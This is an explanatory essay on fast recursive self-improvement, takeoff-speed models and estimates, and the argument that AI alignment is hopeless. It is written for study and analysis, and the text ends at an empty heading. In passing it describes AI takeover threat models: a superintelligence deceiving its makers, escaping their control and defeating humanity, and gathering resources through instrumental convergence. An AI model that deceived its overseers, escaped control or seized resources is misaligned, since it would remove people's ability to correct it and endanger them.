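# Fast recursive self-improvement and whether it would make AI alignment hopeless

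## The argument in six steps

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build even more capable ones. Some people who study AI risk expect that once this process runs with little human help, it will take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, weeks or even hours. According to a pessimistic argument based on this expectation, such a machine could work out how the physical world operates from very little evidence, and humans would have no chance of winning a conflict with it, so research on making it safe is pointless and the only sound course is not to build it.

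The parts of the argument come from texts written over half a century, and some of their writers drew the opposite conclusion.

### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically all intellectual work, from physics to negotiation. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess better than any human, is not a superintelligence because it can only play a few board games.

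Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. In a stock example of failure, someone asks a powerful AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI does what the words asked, but it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to work on the proof and exterminates humanity along the way. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out that this story alarms people only because they already know the behaviour is unfriendly. The engineering task is to give the machine that same understanding and a disposition to act on it. Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, is the main source of the argument in its modern form.

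Recursive self-improvement has a broad sense and a narrow one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the broad sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense the process has already begun. Ord lists AI that finds better algorithms for training neural networks, AI that designs a faster way to multiply matrices, and AI that helps write the code of new AI systems. The narrow sense goes with the term "seed AI", which Yudkowsky coined. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Evidence for the broad process is easy to find, but it does not by itself show that the narrow one is near.

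An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. An example would be AI systems doing the research and making about as much progress in four months as the field made from 2020 to 2025. Some mathematical models describe a stricter case, in which capability would reach infinity at a finite date. The argument doesn't depend on this, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it would literally happen.

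Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Twenty years would be a slow takeoff and a week would be a fast one. *AI Takeoff*, another LessWrong entry, says a "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades. A sudden one is called a "hard takeoff" or, informally, "FOOM". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff gives people time to test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond, and win government support, while a fast one gives them little warning.

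### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every such activity "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though people now cite the passage mostly as a warning. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Alignment researchers try to meet that condition without assuming that the machine will be benevolent by default.

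Yudkowsky supplied much of the rest of the argument in 2001. His default scenario was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He recommended that designers plan for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, and for having to get the first version right, with no irreparable errors. Part of this was ordinary engineering caution. A bridge designer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, even though someone forecasting the bridge's toll revenue should assume half. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

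In 2001 Yudkowsky started from the premise of a very fast takeoff and concluded that people should work on alignment, and soon. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed the year before that humanity "relinquish" certain dangerous technologies, including AI. Yudkowsky did not recommend this, and thought it impossible in practice. He argued that computing power would keep growing and that AI would come within reach of non-compliant states, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wrote that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the planet away from computing should first demonstrate the method on nuclear weapons.

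In 2008, Yudkowsky added the claim about evidence in *That Alien Message*, a short story that casts humanity as the superintelligence. A somewhat cleverer human race discovers that it lives inside a simulation run by slow, rather dim aliens. It infers their physics from a trickle of pictures, deceives them, and escapes into their world within three of their days, which last half a billion years for the humans inside. The moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently, and it includes the claim that a superintelligence could think of general relativity after three video frames of a falling apple.

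That December, Yudkowsky returned to the question of speed in *Hard Takeoff*. Its central comparison is between a bond whose owner keeps the investment constant and one whose owner reinvests the returns. As an invented example, £100 at 10 per cent a year becomes £300 after twenty years if the owner sets the interest aside, and about £673 if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Human researchers have always improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed the same. An AI that improves its own thinking is reinvesting, because its thinking is what produces the improvements.

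Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to stall or to race away. He thought it unlikely to proceed at a pace humans could comfortably follow, because that would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He expected the decisive break to come when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook as well as its own code. He declined to calculate a trajectory because a real one would contain too many jumps and bottlenecks. The post was part of a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to late 2008, with a further round on stage in 2011.

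### The steps, and what each one rests on

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI can improve itself fast. Once AI systems can do AI research, capability rises from human level to far beyond it in a short time.
2. A superintelligence needs little evidence to learn how the world works. It does not have to wait for decades of experiments before it can design new technology.
3. So humans would lose any confrontation with it.
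4. So alignment must work at the first critical attempt, meaning the first time a system is able to defeat humanity, with almost no time to correct a mistake.
5. So alignment research will fail.
6. So the only sound course is not to build such systems.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises, and they are independent. An AI could improve very quickly and still have to wait for results from telescopes and laboratories, and an AI that could infer a great deal from very little data might take thirty years to develop.

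Both premises support step 3, human defeat. Fast improvement gives one system a large lead before anyone reacts. Needing little evidence lets that system turn its lead into technology without a long and visible programme of experiments. If the claim about evidence were false, step 3 would be weaker but could still hold, since a fast-improving AI might still win by breaking into computers, persuading people, or running its experiments openly with human approval. Step 3 also requires an assumption that the list leaves unstated, that superior knowledge leads to victory.

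The argument also assumes that a superintelligence would oppose its makers, but none of the six steps explains why. The usual answer has two parts, and Yudkowsky gives both near the start of "AGI Ruin", an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The first, orthogonality, is that intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI is not automatically kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate reasons to gather resources and prevent interference. An AI that doesn't hate humans may still have a use for the matter and energy they depend on. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be benevolent by default will reject the argument at this point, however fast they think takeoff will be.

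Step 4 makes two claims that depend on different premises. The first is that there is only one attempt, because human defeat would leave nobody to make another. The second is that there is almost no time, because takeoff is fast, as step 1 claims. If takeoff lasted ten years, the shortage of time would ease a good deal, but there would still be only one attempt as long as defeat was total and final. MIRI's essay also treats these as separate burdens, either of which would be a formidable challenge on its own.

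Step 5, the failure of alignment research, depends on the judgement that researchers cannot learn enough from weaker and safer systems to get the dangerous one right. Having only one attempt under time pressure does not guarantee failure, because people sometimes get things right the first time. Someone can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5.

Step 6 also does not follow logically from step 5. If alignment research will fail, not building is the better course, but advising it achieves something only if the people with the computers can be persuaded or forced to refrain. Yudkowsky expressed doubts about this in 2001 and again in "AGI Ruin", where he writes that restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stops completely worldwide. There are also options between building without restriction and not building at all. Ord mentions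 limiting how much capability may rise per month and enforcing pauses when AI reaches set levels. To conclude that not building is "the only sound course", a defender has to argue that these options would fail too.

### Three meanings of "hopeless"

People who call alignment hopeless can mean three quite different things, and much of the quarrelling comes from sliding between them.

Calling alignment "hopeless" can mean that it is impossible in principle, so that no method would ever work, however long people had. The six steps cannot support this claim, because they concern speed, evidence and the number of attempts, while a claim of impossibility would have to show that no aligned design exists. Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, writes in "AGI Ruin" that he does not claim any of the difficulties would be beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited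 retries.

Calling alignment hopeless can mean that success is very unlikely in the time available. This is the claim Yudkowsky makes. It is a forecast about particular researchers with particular methods and a deadline, so it changes if the deadline changes. A halt, meaning an enforced decision not to build superintelligence for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, would give researchers some of the time they lack. On this meaning, the case for a halt is partly a case for doing more alignment research while it lasts, which is in tension with the slogan that such research is pointless.

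Or they can mean that alignment research is a worse use of effort than preventing construction. The truth of this comparison depends little on how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand people could raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point through alignment research, or by three points through work towards a halt. Alignment research would then be the worse use of their time, although one point would still be a great deal for a thousand people to achieve. If the two figures were swapped, alignment research would be the better use, even if it would still probably fail.

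People who make this argument usually move from the forecast in step 5 to the comparison in step 6 without acknowledging the change. Even if alignment is unlikely to be solved in time, concluding that effort belongs elsewhere also requires estimates of the chance of stopping construction and of what each additional person would add to either effort.

Yudkowsky and his institute defend something close to the second and third meanings of the conclusion, and the institute now advises against building superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejects the conclusion. He agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but thinks researchers can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it.

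## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Step 1 of the argument, fast self-improvement, depends on which of two effects is stronger. More capable AI systems add research labour, which speeds up progress, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which slows it down. Yudkowsky described this balance informally in 2008 when he predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall or accelerate rapidly. Economists already had an equation for the same two effects among human researchers, and several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it.

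### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general, and Ord applies it to AI:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the speed at which efficiency rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

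The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice, researchers get in each other's way and discover the same things, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 52 per cent if λ is 0.6, and by 23 per cent if λ is 0.3.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

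Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With β at 0.4, the growth rate that a fixed number of human researchers can achieve falls by 24 per cent each time efficiency doubles. The field therefore has to keep hiring to maintain steady growth.

Now suppose AI systems do all of the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available to run the systems, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = CA

A data centre that runs 1,000 AI researchers would run 2,000 after a doubling of efficiency, without a single extra chip. The model holds C fixed, on the assumption that software would improve much faster than the stock of chips could grow. Putting CA in place of L gives

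Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes

Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right-hand side is constant except A. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress fades. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially. For example, suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and efficiency doubles. The extra labour raises research output by 52 per cent, but the remaining ideas are harder, which cuts that higher output by 24 per cent, so the growth rate is about 15 per cent higher overall. If λ is 0.3 and β is unchanged, the growth rate is about 7 per cent lower.

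In this model, the number of copies of a researcher grows, but the copies never become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if the extra researchers have everything else they need. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that used to serve a thousand humans may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

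### Returns to research effort

Researchers usually combine λ and β into one number, r, the returns to research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the exponents are constant and effort grows steadily, r equals λ/β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the same ratio the "return to R&D".

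Here r always means λ/β, as in Eth and Davidson's definition. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both equal 1 at the threshold, where λ = β, but they can differ otherwise. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 give 1.5 on Eth and Davidson's definition and 1.2 on Ord's.

A hypothetical example from Eth and Davidson shows how r works. One artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a program that can do every task in software research, writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs will need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four AGIs will need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles. Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50 per cent more papers than the last. The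 doublings then take two months, one and a half months, a little over one month, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months.

Ideas get harder to find both when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades, so diminishing returns to research refute the premise of fast takeoff only if the returns diminish faster than the workforce grows.

### Two worked cases

Suppose efficiency initially triples each year, the pace of past algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculations. The exponents below are invented for illustration. After t years, the growth rate is its starting value divided by 1 − (λ−β) × t × ln 3, where ln 3 is about 1.1.

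With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 4.1 years, when efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite less than six months later. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.4, the pace halves after about 9 years. By then efficiency has risen roughly 1,000-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold if it had kept tripling every year.

| Years | Efficiency if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | Efficiency if λ = β (r = 1) | Efficiency if λ = 0.3, β = 0.4 (r = 0.75) |
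|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 217 | 27 | 17 |
| 4 | about 38,000 | 81 | 38 |

The three columns are hard to tell apart in the first year, so anyone watching real systems would need very good measurements to know early which course the systems were following.

The value of r alone doesn't determine how soon the acceleration will come. If λ were 0.15 and β were 0.1, r would still be 1.5, but the pace would take more than sixteen years to rise tenfold, because the growth rate depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio. Growth can therefore stay close to exponential for a decade if λ and β are close together. Yudkowsky claims that a pace people could comfortably follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, but only permanent exponential growth needs that. Eth and Davidson add that people might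 deliberately hold progress near the threshold, restricting it when it seems too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

Both cases leave out a one-off jump in labour when AI takes over the research. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to millions within a few years. Their rough guess was that the extra labour might cut the time it takes software efficiency to double from about six months to one or two months.

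Even if r is below 1 and progress fades, the jump in research labour when AI takes over could cause a short burst of very fast progress. Suppose the jump multiplies research labour by a thousand. With λ at 0.3, the pace becomes about eight times faster, so the thousandfold rise in efficiency that took nine years in the fading case takes about fourteen months. At the end of that time, progress is still four times faster than before AI took over.

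With λ at 0.6, the same jump would make progress 63 times faster, and progress would speed up another tenfold within 24 days. The 24-day figure is not credible, because training a new model can take months.

### Rounds of improvement take time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A system helps produce a better one, which can contribute only after it has been built. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

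Like AI self-improvement, feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker happens in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. These steps are usually short enough to ignore. Rounds of AI improvement can last months or years, and a model that ignores them produces infinities that would not otherwise appear.

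Suppose each round of self-improvement adds the square of the current capability, starting from 1. In the continuous version of this rule, capability reaches infinity at time 1. In rounds of fixed length, it goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, more than three million. This growth is very fast, but capability is still finite on any given date because only finitely many rounds have taken place. A fixed round length therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, where capability would reach infinity on a definite date, however large the gains per round.

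Ord's singularity theorem states that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time and the total gain from those rounds is unbounded. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

A small difference in how quickly rounds of self-improvement shorten can decide whether capability becomes infinite in finite time. The rounds must shrink toward zero length for this to happen, but that alone is not enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit, though slowly: the first thousand rounds take about seven and a half years. Capability would then stay finite at any given time, even if every round multiplied it by an astronomical factor. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, the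 total time is finite. Capability would then become infinite within that time even if each round's gain were smaller than the last, provided that the gains add up without limit.

Ord illustrates this with a model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning. Suppose AIs do the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the AIs, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

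That tidy series is Ord's retelling. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing costs halved every four years. In his model, the halving time would drop to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and the artificial community would grow with the money spent on it. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human community, his equations reached infinity in about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget they took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years.

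Solomonoff wrote that infinities like these usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, and he doubted in particular that anyone could count on costs falling exponentially forever. He still thought it very likely that the scientific workforce would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case.

### What a three-month floor does

Suppose, in the tidy version, that no round can take less than three months, because making chips or training models takes that long. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and a quarter of a year, and every later doubling also takes a quarter of a year. Speed therefore no longer becomes infinite at year four. Computers are then 32 times faster than at the start, and their speed grows sixteenfold per year. By year five they are 512 times faster than at the start, and by year ten more than 500 million times faster. At the original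 pace of one doubling every two years, they would have been 32 times faster by year ten.

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely. The loops that improve AI take anywhere from decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology) to months (finding a better way to train a model from scratch) to seconds (an AI rewriting the software tools around itself). The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency gains also shorten training runs and experiments, so generation time could fall for a while as AI improves. That would make the floor lower than today's figures suggest, but no one has given a good reason to think it would be zero.

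Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. At first, progress is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at machine speed, if each round improves capability by a constant percentage, or linear if each round adds only a constant amount. Eventually capability levels off at some ceiling.

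Self-improvement could stop at a lower level than people tend to assume. It might be limited by the best neural network that silicon chips can run, or by a lack of training data for some skills, well before it reaches the limits of intelligence. The mathematics of acceleration doesn't guarantee that the process would produce a superintelligence, which the argument that alignment would be hopeless depends on.

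An approaching asymptote would also be hard to recognise. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after looks like the start of one, but capability would stay finite at every date if that pattern continued. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of beating a player of fixed strength, so those odds have grown exponentially.

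### Too fast for people without an asymptote

All this is a good reply to anyone who claims that AI will become infinitely capable on a particular date. It is less reassuring against the pessimistic argument, which requires only that AI improve too fast for people to react, and the time people need to react is fixed.

Suppose a thorough safety evaluation of a new AI system takes six months. If efficiency triples every year, the newest systems are about 1.7 times as efficient when the evaluation ends. If progress runs ten times faster, with no further acceleration, they are 243 times as efficient, and the evaluation describes a system several generations out of date. Ord makes the same point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of human-speed progress each year.

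Solomonoff worried about this in 1985. He asked readers to imagine the advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year. He noted that people had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

Progress that is slowing down can still be uncomfortably fast. In one of Eth and Davidson's scenarios, r is only 0.7. Software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They very roughly compare this to the yearly improvement of leading systems in 2025 from better software, better chips and more spending combined, except that it would start from systems that could already do all AI research unaided.

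A minimum generation time gives people a chance to examine each new system before it starts building its successor. If every round takes three months, they get four such chances a year, whereas the continuous model has none.

### Adding up the feedback loops

The growth equation includes only one way that better software leads to more progress. Cunningham and colleagues draw a network of such routes and measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

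The baseline model has two loops. In the self-feedback loop, the better existing algorithms are, the harder it usually is to improve them by a given percentage. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole system is the sum of the strengths of all its loops. If that sum is above 1, progress accelerates even without growth in human labour or computing power. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out.

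Suppose, as an invented example, that the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.6. Suppose also that algorithms 1 per cent more efficient make AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, which speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.3 per cent. The two loops add up to 0.9, so progress fades. If the same gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.5 per cent, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate. In the growth equation with AI labour, the self-feedback loop is 1−β and the core loop is λ. Their sum is Ord's exponent, so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, as before.

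Cunningham and colleagues use the condition to correct Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They use "intelligence explosion" in its strict sense, but full automation doesn't guarantee even an ordinary acceleration. Even if AI systems could do every research task as well as people, the sum could stay below 1 if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. Their rough calibration puts the sum below 1 at present, though it appears to be rising.

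The elasticities may change, which is the main weakness of any forecast that extends today's values. AIs doing research may end up waiting for something they cannot supply themselves, such as human judgement about which projects are worth pursuing, chips for experiments, or data. Each shortage would weaken the core loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others, and expect this to produce temporary "growth spurts".

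Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computation from 100 units to 55. Unlimited improvement would cut it to 50, so overall efficiency could at most double. Progress would look explosive to the people working on the improvable process, and then it would stall. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already near its limit. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

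The baseline model holds computing power fixed, which leaves out some feedback loops that favor acceleration. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. With these loops included, self-improvement can accelerate even if software improvements alone would fade. These loops are slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take years to build.

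### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability. The condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate doesn't include broad capabilities, the ones useful in the wider economy. An AI could keep getting better at making AI training more efficient while its ability to run a company or treat patients improved slowly.

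The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well has an extra term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. It measures whether the benefit that broad capabilities get from better algorithms grows or shrinks as algorithms improve. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so algorithmic progress is accelerating, but the superelasticity is −0.3 because the data needed for practical skills is running out. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows down while algorithmic progress keeps accelerating.

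They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably favour work whose results a computer can check quickly, such as software, games and mathematics. Ord similarly argues that unlimited computing efficiency would solve many problems but might not produce good performance in fields without a clear way to score answers, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

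This distinction matters because the system that defeats humanity in step 3 would have to be good at much more than shortening training runs. A measured acceleration in algorithmic efficiency would not by itself show that such a system was close. This is little reassurance, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system working to improve benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, and an AI that could learn that way while in use could quickly turn its narrow lead into a broad one.

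## What the evidence says about the speed

In the growth model, fully automated AI research accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. No company has automated all its research yet, so researchers have had to estimate r from the history of human research, and these estimates are rough.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of papers in each subfield as a stand-in for research effort, and compared it with existing estimates of how quickly the algorithms became more efficient. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. For language models, which have the highest estimate, the 90 per cent credible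 interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7, so they are consistent with anything from progress that fades quickly to progress that accelerates sharply.

Counting papers misses a lot of relevant work. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique inspired by computer vision, so the language-model count leaves out some of the work that improved them. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield and had to assume that progress was constant.

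A second method used OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. With its central figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used the estimates based on papers to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the exponents across the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each later doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. This holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

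The 17-month estimate depends heavily on an unusually high value of λ, 1.40. The growth model normally caps λ at 1, because a higher value would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. With r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. But if λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and progress doesn't accelerate.

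On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in labour when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that jump separately. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

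Chan and colleagues give further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Past software progress took place while computing power was growing very fast, and some algorithms, such as the Transformer design behind most current language models, pay off only at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r might therefore be lower than the historical estimates. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Economists have also tested the equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

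### Chips for experiments

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Of these, r captures only diminishing returns.

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. A vast automated workforce would still be useful if it could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Otherwise, the supply of chips would limit research output, and adding researchers would eventually achieve almost nothing.

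Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, each needs the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it for computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they could look at how the companies changed their mix of the two.

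When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers can replace chips quite easily. But frontier models were also getting much bigger, so an experiment close to the frontier was becoming more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-scale experiments instead, the elasticity was about zero, which means that adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress. An intelligence explosion from software alone would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

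Their data aren't good enough to show which version is right. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they filled in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. For computing power, they relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90 per cent of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The second answer is especially uncertain, because a constant ratio assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

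Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are informative, but not if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which benefit from the same algorithms.

There is some evidence on each side. Researchers have been able to extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones. But Josephson reports in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

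Ho and Whitfill worked through a case halfway between the two answers. If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips raises effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, so even the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. Progress would then slow down, although the jump in labour could still make it very fast for a while.

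Software progress could speed up a lot even if computing power firmly limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines a formula in which progress depends on both researchers and chips, and neither can fully replace the other. With the setting he considers, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about thirty times. That rules out a true explosion, but a year of progress at today's rate would still take only about twelve days. The thirtyfold figure follows from the formula and isn't a measurement.

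Data could also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by letting models generate attempts and learn from the ones that work. This method suits AI research fairly well because a program can often check whether a change made training faster, but it is less suited to biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment.

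### Tasks that are hard to automate

If AI takes over most of a researcher's work and leaves one essential part to people, that part limits how fast the research can go. Tadepalli (2026) models this problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in late October. His model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, from the amount of work an AI gets out of each chip, which he calls efficiency.

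In this model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times. But automating more tasks also spreads the same chips over more work, so progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated separate returns on capability and efficiency, with 1 as the threshold, as for r. To estimate capability he used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate, and it has doubled every four to seven months. The return on capability was 3.45, well above the threshold, and the return on efficiency was 1.07, barely above it. Both 95 per cent intervals extend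 below 1. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible range, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of runs.

The model puts no limits on computing power for experiments or training. A shortage of either would lower the 49 per cent figure, so it is not a forecast. The model is more useful for showing how much the result depends on one number, the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient. None of the simulations with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

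Little is known about how quickly AI could take over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes the bottlenecks these tasks create, but they say that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

### Training runs

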